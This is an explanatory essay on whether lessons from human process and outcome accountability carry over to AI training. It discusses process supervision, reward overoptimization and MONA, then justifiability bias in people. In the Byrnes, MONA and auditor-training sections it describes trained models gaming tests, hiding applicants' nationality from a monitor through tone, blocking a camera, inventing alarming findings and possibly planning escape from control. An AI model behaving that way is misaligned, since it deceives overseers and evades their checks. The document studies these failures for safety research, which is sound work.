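*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, compares learning by trial and error with learning from an expert coach. During practice, success may hardly matter if the learner can concentrate on improving technique, and a more advanced learner can ask the coach whether a new strategy might work better. Anthropic uses this comparison to introduce three safety benefits it expects from process supervision. People will continue to understand the steps that AI systems take, because the systems will have to justify those steps before anyone encourages them. Training will not reward success achieved by inscrutable or harmful means. Evaluators will be able to penalize steps such as deception or acquiring resources as soon as they appear.

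The premise that coaching helps people learn faster is plausible, but it supports the conclusion about safety only if we also assume that the coach sees every step that matters and can recognize a harmful one. For example, a running coach who watches every training session may still not know that the runner is taking drugs.

Coaches also rely on results. They know which techniques to teach because athletes have won with them, and clubs choose coaches partly by their record. Anthropic proposes to reward processes for their "efficacy and comprehensibility," and it is hard to see how anyone could judge efficacy without looking at results at some point. In the same document, Anthropic writes that constantly testing its own research against a source of "ground truth" is usually crucial for scientific progress. An expert coach can pass on knowledge of what works to a learner below the coach's level,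 but has less to offer a learner beyond it. Anthropic's claim is similarly limited, since it says process-oriented learning may be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities."

OpenAI's argument for process supervision resembles a teacher's practice of giving marks for working. OpenAI argues that rewarding steps people approve of is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, while rewarding the final answer may reinforce a process that nobody would approve. It adds that the safer method does not reduce performance, at least in mathematics, and calls this a "negative alignment tax."

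The evidence for the negative alignment tax was a count of correct final answers. In Lightman and colleagues' test, the reward model trained on step labels picked solutions with the correct answer more often than one trained on final answers, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. This is a good reason to use step labels, but OpenAI did not measure the safety benefit. That benefit follows only if the model actually works by the steps it writes down, which grading the steps cannot establish. In mathematics, people also endorse a step because it is correct, which is little evidence that they would recognize a harmful step in a business plan.

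### Two objections from Byrnes

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, raises two problems that apply even if people judge every step well. The first concerns an AI asked to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI repeatedly thinks, prints a proposed step and carries it out. A person occasionally audits a printout, and the AI is trained on the verdict. Byrnes calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game" because each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, even though the printouts look like a process when read in order. Training rewards whatever kind of thinking produces printouts that score well.

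The AI might use the unseen time to devise a way of escaping human control, and print the first move of that plan. Nothing in the set-up ensures that the printouts describe all the thinking that matters, though the advocates hope they do. Training even favours some of the skills a dangerous plan would need, because an AI gets better audits if it reasons well about means and ends, invents new strategies and predicts how the auditor will react.

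The point applies to any step score. In the flower-bed problem from the first section, the score for "3 × 6 = 18" is an outcome score for the computation that produced that line. Dividing a solution into steps shortens the stretches of unseen computation but doesn't remove them. Doctors' case notes are also the product of thinking that no reviewer observed. Process supervision and process accountability among people both depend on how much can go on between one visible step and the next, so the objection doesn't show that they differ.

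Christiano had seen a version of this problem. To predict what an overseer would approve of, an agent might pursue goals of its own in its internal work. He proposed making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would rate it highly. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit the amount of unseen computing between understandable steps. Byrnes agrees that a system with very little unseen thinking would not be worrying, but doubts it could do much that is useful.

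The other objection is that a system trained this way is unlike any employee. A bored employee who doesn't care whether the project succeeds still knows there is a meeting with the boss next week and a performance review in two months. The employee also has to deal with any replies to the emails they send. In the training scheme Byrnes has in mind, the auditor judges each step before anyone carries it out, and the verdict changes only the behaviour that led to that step. The only goal the system learns is therefore to make its next proposal look good in an audit.

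Byrnes illustrates this with an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then be at the gates of heaven to judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. When the world doesn't end, the employee believes the same thing about the next email. Such a person considers an action's consequences only if the boss would foresee them and have an opinion about them. Byrnes concludes that projects run this way would go badly unless the auditor knew nearly as much about them as the AI system did.

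This objection applies to some forms of process supervision more than others. If training uses the total of the step scores, an early step gets credit when it helps later steps score well, so training rewards some looking ahead within a solution. The strict version, which researchers now also call MONA, deliberately removes that credit. Byrnes also assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, roughly as a brain does over a lifetime, and warns that the conclusions may not hold for systems based on language models. Where the objection does apply, it removes much of the support that human institutions could give to process supervision, because people who answer for their process also live with the results, and that may be part of why process accountability works for them.

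### A narrower aim

In an online exchange with Byrnes, Karnofsky denied having promised that the system would do no dangerous planning internally. He said the hope was "merely" that if training doesn't specifically reward unintended behaviour, "there's a chance we won't get it."

Byrnes explains this aim by separating two ways in which an AI could come to seek power. In one, the AI never seeks power during training, then suddenly does so when it sees an opportunity. Process-based supervision doesn't try to prevent this. In the other, the AI occasionally does something slightly improper in the real world, such as gaining a little money or influence, and does better at its task as a result. Nobody notices, training rewards the behaviour, and it becomes bolder and more skilful. The remedy is to let the system think only where it cannot affect the outside world, to judge its proposal before anyone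 acts on it, and to update only the thinking behind that proposal. Then no reward depends on what an action achieved in the world, and this holds even if the thinking itself is completely hidden.

Byrnes accepts that this would work against the gradual problem but doesn't accept that it makes the sudden one much easier to solve. The narrower argument is the strongest in this section, and it doesn't depend on comparisons with telescopes, coaches or teachers. It rests on what the training signal can and cannot reward, which developers control directly. It connects to research on people through the auditors, who still have to judge whether a proposal is good.

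### Why managers who distrust people want results

Managers tend to draw the opposite conclusion from distrust. In *Accountability and Ideology*, Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) asked working managers to choose between process and outcome accountability. According to Big Think, the 75 business students and executives in the first study rated themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, then considered three cases. In one, they learned very little about the company. In another, a school board could judge teachers by test scores or by expert observation of their lessons. In the last, a company that wanted to prevent racial discrimination could either train staff and monitor hiring decisions or check whether the share of African-Americans in each type of job fell below the national figure.

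Conservatives leaned towards outcome accountability for the unnamed company and the teachers, while liberals leaned towards process accountability. These preferences reversed on discrimination. Patil and colleagues attribute the reversal to trust. Liberals were more suspicious of corporations and conservatives of public schools, and each side wanted strict outcome accountability for the people it distrusted. One liberal who wanted companies to meet numerical targets said of their leaders, "I'm afraid I don't trust their hearts (are) in this."

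Managers said they judged employees they distrusted by results because process is easy to fake. Patil and colleagues call this "cosmetic compliance". For example, a personnel department can appear to follow every equal-opportunity rule while minority employees advance no further than before. Tetlock and Mellers describe "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour that serve to quiet outside critics.

These findings are about what managers prefer and don't show which system works better on untrustworthy people. The researchers also asked about politics before presenting the cases, which may have made the answers more political. In a second study, the political divide disappeared when managers had clear evidence about how trustworthy the employees were and how reliably effort led to success.

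Evidence of cheating changed fewer minds than one might expect. When told that teachers had secretly adjusted test scores, conservatives mostly wanted stricter outcome accountability. Liberals blamed the outcome system for driving teachers to cheat and wanted to judge process instead. This fits Tetlock and colleagues' more general finding that managers who discover cheating under their preferred system would rather adjust that system than replace it.

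Managers and AI safety researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether to judge process or outcomes because they expect different misconduct. Suppose a teacher writes excellent lesson plans and teaches well when observed, but otherwise teaches very little. A review of process finds nothing wrong, but the pupils' test scores may reveal the problem. Another teacher alters the answer sheets, so the scores look fine and only someone who watches how the teacher got them can find out. Managers who want outcome accountability are mostly worried about the first kind of teacher. Karnofsky worries about a model that, like the second teacher, makes its results look better than they were. It writes code that seems to work but also tampers with the programming environment to improve its apparent performance. Checking the result more often doesn't help if the model can change what the check reports.

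Firms also face this problem. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company. A firm can survive some manipulation and change the bonus scheme when it finds out. But advocates of process supervision fear that AI systems could be capable enough that finding out afterwards would be too late. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any manipulation that succeeds undetected.

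The managers' objection also applies to process supervision. Byrnes expects that audits would train a system to write proposals that look better than they are, and that its explanations would gradually become manipulative wherever auditors couldn't check them. Karnofsky answers that a habit of overselling plans is not the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI out of human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. The advocates are therefore accepting a failure that may be more common because they consider it less harmful. That choice makes sense as long as the system can only make proposals. Once it can also act without anyone checking, it could write reassuring steps and do something else, and its evaluators would face both kinds of misconduct at once.

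## How the pressure of training differs from the pressure on a person

Accountability affects people mostly through their expectations. Teachers who know that an inspector is coming, for example, prepare for the visit. People imagine the judgment, worry about it, want it to go well and wonder why somebody thought it necessary. In many of the laboratory studies, the only treatment was telling participants that they would be interviewed, so any change had to happen before the interview.

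The training update acts on replies a model has already written, so it works just as well whether or not the model anticipates it. A model may still do so, since the AI safety organization Apollo Research reports that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour.

### What people read into being judged

Patil and colleagues suspect that the message people read into an accountability system matters more than whether it covers process or outcomes. For example, an experimenter can tell people to "justify/defend your views" or ask them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do." The listener may be a teammate, a neutral expert or a member of a rival group, and may want to grade people or to learn from them. Other researchers have found that close monitoring, when it signals distrust, makes people less creative, less trustworthy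 and less willing to do the small favours that organizations depend on.

Process accountability can convey trust or distrust. Managers sometimes impose procedures because they doubt that their staff could choose sound ones, and Patil and colleagues expect this kind to do less good than a friendly interview. They suggest that managers show how a procedure helps somebody (for example, that air traffic rules protect passengers) and let staff argue against rules that no longer work. They expect that staff who feel trusted would then be more willing to abandon a bad procedure. The chapter doesn't test these hypotheses.

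A trainer could put a respectful explanation in a model's prompt, and the model might write differently because of it, as it might after any change in wording. But the training update would still depend only on the scores.

### Which explanations need feelings

The explanations that researchers have offered for the human findings can be sorted by what they require:

| Explanation | What it requires | Present in training? |
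|---|---|---|
| Answering for results makes people tense and rigid | Anxiety | No |
| People think more freely when a defensible method keeps them safe | Reassurance | No |
| Interviews convey respect, and close monitoring conveys distrust | Caring how others see one | No |
| People who don't know what the evaluator wants consider all sides | A wish for approval, and continuing uncertainty | No |
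| Judging the process shows people how to do the task | Usable information | Yes, if the update keeps the step scores apart |
| People adopt the methods that evaluators approve of, even poor ones | A score that favours those methods | Yes |
| People who answer for results neglect how they got them | A score that ignores the method | Yes |
| People game measures that nobody understands well | A score that rises for the wrong reasons | Yes |

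Most of the proposed benefits of process accountability are in the upper half of the table. Of the benefits, only guidance clearly carries over to training. The proposed harms, conformity and gaming, require only a score, so they carry over almost fully.

In many of the successful experiments, people did not know the evaluator's views (fourth row). A trainer could keep the grading standard out of every prompt, but this would achieve little, because the model would still learn the grader's preferences from the scores.

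Models in training also conform for a different reason than people do. In Tetlock's early experiments, people moved towards the audience's view because they wanted its approval. A model can learn similar behaviour without wanting approval, and even when the grader gives no credit for agreeing.

### Agreement without a wish for approval

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training spreads habits that the reward doesn't mention. They borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that an observer can judge from the text alone, it is

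$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is the amount of the trait in a reply, $T$ is its average over all replies the model might give, and $\omega$ is the probability of a reply after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user. If an update makes each of these 1.1 times as likely and each of the others 0.9 times as likely, agreement rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. The trait spreads because it occurs in the replies that the update favours, even if it isn't the reason for their high scores. Soubki and colleagues mention silver foxes that a Soviet geneticist bred only for tameness, but that also developed floppy ears within a few generations.

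Their main experiment used a very small language model and arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from another person. In different training runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight replies to each question, for a total of 12,800 scored replies. The researchers then tested the models on a fixed set of 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and checked whether the answer changed when they swapped one wrong suggestion for another.

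Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with less accurate suggestions hardly followed the wrong ones at all. The threshold probably falls there because a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess among four options.

Outcome supervision failed here even though the grader was perfectly accurate. Training rewarded correct answers, and following suggestions was an easy way to get them. The remedy therefore differs from the one for people. Hiding the audience's opinion makes people think harder, but these models saw many opinions in training, and this did no harm when the opinions didn't help them find correct answers.

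The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, to within 0.033 at the end of training. Because the equation is true by definition, the match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough replies. They describe it as a way to account for changes between one stage of training and the next, not to forecast them. The effect of the suggestions is more informative, but it comes from one model with half a billion parameters, which may have found copying much easier than arithmetic. A model that already multiplies reliably would have less to gain from copying.

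Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Van der Weij and colleagues from four AI organizations, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common. They test it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

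Training on more kinds of task plausibly favors the habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can earn reward in about 100 updates, while the habit can earn it in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn reward in only about 10 updates, and the habit still can in all 1,000. Similarly, an employee who moved to a new department every week might learn little about any department's work but a lot about how the company appraises its staff.

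*Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical toy model. Its hypothesis is that reasoning about reward becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even when such reasoning is very rare at the start. There is some evidence from real models that training can strengthen such a tendency. Apollo Research found that a model trained to reward-hack was more than twice as sensitive to its grader's preferences as the unmodified model.

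### Choosing the best of a thousand

Selection can also be far stronger in training than anything most people experience. An analyst may throw away two drafts and hand in the third, while training can compare hundreds of thousands of attempts. The grader's mistakes in any of those comparisons can affect what the model learns.

Suppose a grader's score for an attempt is the attempt's true quality plus an error:

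$$S = Q + E$$

Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Someone collects $n$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Since quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, half of any score is quality on average, and the other half is error. If $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal numbers, the winner's average quality is

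$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 10 attempts, $m_n$ is 1.54, so the winner's quality is about 1.09. For 1,000 attempts, $m_n$ is 3.24 and the quality is about 2.29. The error grows by the same amount, so the winner's score overstates its quality by a factor of two. Stronger selection is still worthwhile because quality keeps rising.

Now suppose the grader has a blind spot, so that one attempt in a hundred, whatever its quality, earns 10 extra points for something it happens to contain.

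| Attempts | Winner's average quality, normal errors only | Winner's average quality, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With 10 attempts, there is a 90% chance that none hits the blind spot, so the blind spot does little damage. With 100, at least one probably hits it, and that attempt wins even if it is mediocre. With 1,000, about ten hit it, and the winner is effectively chosen from those ten. The search is now a hundred times larger than with 10 attempts, but quality has barely improved. The winner's average score has risen to about 12, so anyone who watched only the scores would think the search was going very well.

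Quality would eventually start rising again in this example, because the bonus is always 10 points and only quality can separate the attempts that get it. Errors without an upper limit are worse. Suppose one attempt in 100 has an error above 4, and errors ten times as large are only a hundred times rarer, so one attempt in 10,000 has an error above 40. A quality above 4 occurs only once in about 30,000 attempts, and one above 40 never occurs in practice. With enough attempts, the one with the biggest error wins, and the winner's average quality falls back towards zero, the average for a random attempt.

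Training shifts probabilities a little with each update rather than keeping one attempt and discarding the rest, but many small shifts in the same direction add up to strong selection. The selection in human experiments is mostly as weak as in the top row of the table, or weaker, so a grader whose mistakes did no harm in those experiments could still be dangerous in training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Then they selected for high scores from the smaller models, by picking the best of many replies or by reinforcement learning. The large model's score rose at first and then often fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-$n$ selection they fitted the large model's score with

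$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the original model would produce. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. In the example with normal errors, quality is about 0.93 times $d$ for 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts alike, so $\beta$ is practically zero and there is no peak. A positive $\beta$ means that the grader makes mistakes of a more exploitable kind.

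The problem has not gone away with better models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half the training targeted false alarms. This auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised a false alarm. Comparing two pieces of work evidently left fewer mistakes to exploit than rating each alone, at least at this strength of selection. Unlike the 2022 study, Rosu and Wang's did not trace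 how quality changes as selection grows.

### Removing the reward for what happens later

A better grader is one defence against strong selection. Another is to restrict what the selection can act on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," does this for tasks with several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives step $i$ credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow, up to the last step $T$. MONA gives it credit only for its own:

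$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

$r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step. The approval term, $r^A_i$, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

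Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model choosing a step in ordinary training can gain from controlling every later state and reward, but under MONA it can gain only from controlling the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A model trained with MONA may still have reason to mislead the overseer about the current step, but it has no reason to set up a trick that would benefit it in later steps.

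In their first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems in plain language. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness. Then it wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. The model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy, for instance by giving them all the same right answer.

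Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1 point, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough ones or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.6 points for thorough tests and 2.0 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. Under MONA, the step earns 1 point either way, so training favours neither. This stops training from making the tests worse, but it doesn't teach the model to write thorough ones, because the scoring ignores thoroughness.

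The results fit this reasoning. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back, and MONA's did better. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is rather artificial, because they prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing the nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale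 from 0 to 1.

The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of 61,468 dollars and expenses of 61,113, who wanted to borrow 5,000. The summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio." When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it described "very little disposable income." Swapping nationalities made this model's decisions much worse but didn't change those of the MONA model, which were about as good as they could be without the forbidden information.

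The experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes a model to hide information. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, yet the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

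The third experiment used a toy world on a grid, where a simple program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. There were two boxes, and a camera ended the round when it detected one going in. The program could score with both if it first pushed one in front of the camera. With full credit for later rewards, it learned to do this. With MONA, it scored with one box and did not block the camera. The researchers also tried intermediate versions that counted rewards a few steps ahead. When the approval estimates were inaccurate, looking further ahead improved performance, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

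The source of the approval also mattered. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan. The hidden signals returned, because a slanted summary now earned more approval. An overseer under MONA must therefore judge whether a step looks like a good idea, without checking how it worked out.

Developers can make this change by deleting terms from a sum, but no employer can impose it on a person, except perhaps on the employee Byrnes imagined, who expects the world to end before each email goes out.

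Developers who use MONA give up some performance. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, defeated the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. Flattering a user also takes only one step. The approval score has errors too, and strong selection can exploit them, as in the blind spot example. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers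 could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

### Schools and firms select too

Contrasting training with a single person facing a single interview may seem unfair, because institutions also select, sometimes harshly. Firms that lose money close, whatever their managers intended. A school system that renews contracts according to test scores will, over the years, keep the teachers whose pupils score well. Some of them will be good teachers and some will drill their pupils in last year's questions. This happens even if none of them ever thinks about the contract.

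*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training and commerce as the same kind of process. In training, developers keep the copies of a model whose actions earn reward. In commerce, a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks a rule. The comparison is sound within limits. It suggests that human evidence from studies of how schools and firms distort their own measures is more relevant to training than evidence from experiments in which a student expects an interview.

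Training still scores behavior far more often than institutions do. A teacher who works for thirty years gets about thirty sets of annual results, while the small training run by Palandye and colleagues scored about 186,000 solutions. Institutions also have time to notice when a measure has gone wrong, and the people in them can complain. *Alignment by Socialization* adds that customers and platforms at least apply human judgments. An automatic scorer that checks only whether the task is complete rewards completing it even when people would have wanted the agent to stop.

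Another reply is that training can not only select for a score but also change what a model tends to do in situations it never met in training, much as an upbringing or a company's culture does for people. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, contrast this with the economist's usual remedy, a contract that pays for the desired action. In their mathematical model, an agent practises certain actions in some situations, and its preferences shift to fit them. The trainer does best to overshoot. To correct a lenient inspector, for example, an employer would demand too much strictness in the practice cases so that the inspector is about right in the others. This works if the trainer knows how preferences can shift, but a trainer who must allow for many possibilities cannot count on any benefit outside the practised situations.

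Experiments on language models offer some support for the hopeful view. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

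Teaching reasons may work better than rewarding good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Fear of losing a job can lead teachers to teach to the test, but here training produced a similar result without that fear.

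It is uncertain how often the wider kind of learning occurs. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who rewards good reasoning on mathematics problems can't assume that the habit will extend to business plans, just as a school can't assume that a pupil who has learned to show the working in mathematics will reason as carefully in other subjects.

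## Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who expect to justify a choice sometimes pick the option that is easiest to defend instead of the one they would otherwise think best. This tendency, called justifiability bias, isn't laziness, since people often work harder when they expect to explain themselves. The best-known demonstration adds an option that almost nobody chooses.

### A beer that almost nobody buys

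In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) had 372 marketing students choose between products described by two numbers. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. The better choice depends on whether ten more points of quality are worth 90 cents to the buyer.

Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy, which cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75. It was plainly worse than the $2.80 beer, which had the same rating and a lower price, but not plainly worse than the $1.90 beer. Other students saw a different decoy, which cost $2.20 and had a rating of 65. It was plainly worse than the $1.90 beer only. Students could not learn from either decoy what ten points of quality are worth, so neither should have affected their choice between the original two beers.

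Simonson promised one group that their choices would stay confidential. He told the other group that the class would evaluate their choices, listed by name, and might ask for their reasons.

| Share choosing the $2.80 beer | Confidential | Might have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 64% | 73% |
| With the $3.10 decoy | 67% | 87% |
| With the $2.20 decoy | 57% | 53% |

Swapping one decoy for the other changed the share by 10 points in the confidential group and by 34 points in the group that might have to justify its choices. Across the beer choice and a similar choice between cars, the decoys' effect was about 17 points larger when people expected to justify their choices.

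Simonson attributes this to students not knowing their classmates' tastes. A classmate might not accept that quality matters more than price, but nobody can deny that the $2.80 beer is better than the $3.10 one. That argument is true and easy to state, but it has no bearing on the choice between the two serious options. In a separate study, a student who had rated distance as far more important than variety thought aloud while choosing a supermarket. The student first picked the nearest one, then noticed that one of the two more distant supermarkets beat the other on both distance and variety, and switched to it.

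Guesses about the audience still mattered. Knowing they would have to justify their choice made students hardly more likely to pick the cheap beer, even with a decoy in its favour, apparently because they expected the class to respect quality.

The evidence that accountability strengthens the decoy effect is mixed. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*, found that a decoy influenced which job candidate individuals and groups chose only when they knew they would have to justify their decision process. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, tested 242 students on similar choices. Students chose the option the decoy favoured 68% of the time in the control group and 76% of the time in the accountable group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about half of the accountable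 students said afterwards that they had expected to explain themselves, so the treatment may have been too weak. It is safer to conclude that accountability doesn't remove the decoy effect and may strengthen it.

A third group read a reminder that they might regret their choice, and only 41% chose the favoured option. Connolly and colleagues suggest that a reason good enough for other people may not satisfy the person who has to live with the result.

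The effect is also less common outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* counts only five studies that found it with options that were not highly stylized. Someone buying a television looks at the pictures on the screens rather than comparing scores of 7.3 and 8.8. Animals show the effect too, as *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) points out, so a need for justification can't be its only cause. But an evaluator who reads a written argument for a decision is more like a participant in the experiments than a shopper, because the argument has already reduced the options to a few comparable points.

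### Finding a use for every fact

Accountability can also make people use information they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned details such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Other students had already rated these details as worthless for predicting grades. The experimenters mentioned that the university average was about 3.0, and that participants could give that figure if they had no useful information.

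Accountable students expected a taped interview about how they formed impressions. The table shows how far the predictions were from the average:

| | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and worthless details | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Facts about his tennis and his mood would lower the accountable students' prediction for the hard-working Robert from roughly 3.6 to 3.1. When the extra facts were relevant (that Robert enjoyed his courses, for instance), accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't just being cautious. They used whatever facts they had, relevant or not. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades, while another took the tennis as a sign of energy, and therefore of good grades.

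A second scenario, about a psychotherapy patient, showed the same pattern. The result may not extend to experienced professionals, though. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that in earlier studies, irrelevant evidence also swayed auditors, but accountability did not change how much it swayed them.

### Standard practice as cover

In organizations, the most defensible choice is often the usual one. Patil and colleagues describe critics' fear that employees will follow accepted procedures and then excuse poor results by saying they did all they could within best practice.

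Suppose a doctor can prescribe the protocol drug, which cures 80% of similar patients, or another drug that the doctor has good reason to think would cure 85%. When a treatment fails, a review panel blames the doctor only if they departed from the protocol. The risk of blame is zero with the protocol drug and 15% with the other. A doctor who wants to avoid blame will choose the protocol drug, despite expecting it to cure fewer patients, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong in the case notes.

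Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found something similar when professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Thinking about regret does not always prevent this. Connolly and colleagues cite a later experiment by Simonson in which thinking about regret made people favour an expensive, reputable brand over a cheaper unknown one, because they could use its reputation as an excuse.

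### When the audience's views are unknown

Keeping the evaluator's opinion secret is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability. The reason comes from experiments that Tetlock began publishing in 1983. In a larger experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four policy questions, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they didn't know. The rest answered anonymously.

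On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, people's opinions averaged 5.5 with a liberal audience, 4.4 with a conservative one and 4.8 with no audience. Opinions differed in this way only when people wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions. Tetlock and colleagues had expected a quick, almost automatic shift whatever the order. Instead, people seem to have thought of arguments the listener would like and partly persuaded themselves.

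People who expected the unknown audience wrote more complex thoughts. Scorers gave a text 1 if its writer saw only one side of an issue and 3 if the writer clearly recognized two. The average was 2.05 for the unknown audience, compared with 1.56 for no audience and about 1.7 for the known ones. The typical text was nearly one-sided with no audience and hinted at a second side with the unknown one. Among people who had already stated their opinions, though, expecting the unknown audience reduced complexity from 1.64 to 1.39.

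Seeing more sides of an issue doesn't necessarily improve judgment, and opinions on the death penalty can't be scored as right or wrong. The students who gave so much weight to Robert's tennis also expected an interviewer whose views they didn't know, and their thoughts were more complex too. The students choosing beers didn't know the tastes of the class that might question their choices, which made the decoy argument attractive. An unknown audience encourages people to look for whatever is hardest to attack, which can be a fair-minded opinion or an indisputable fact about a decoy they would never have chosen.

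### The same bias without the worry

In people, beliefs about the evaluator are enough to produce the bias. Simonson asked another 100 students to predict how the class would react, and they expected choices supported by a decoy to be easier to justify and to draw less criticism. Nobody tested whether the class judged such choices more favourably. A model would learn from its scores to favour decoy-supported options only if its graders found the argument for them convincing.

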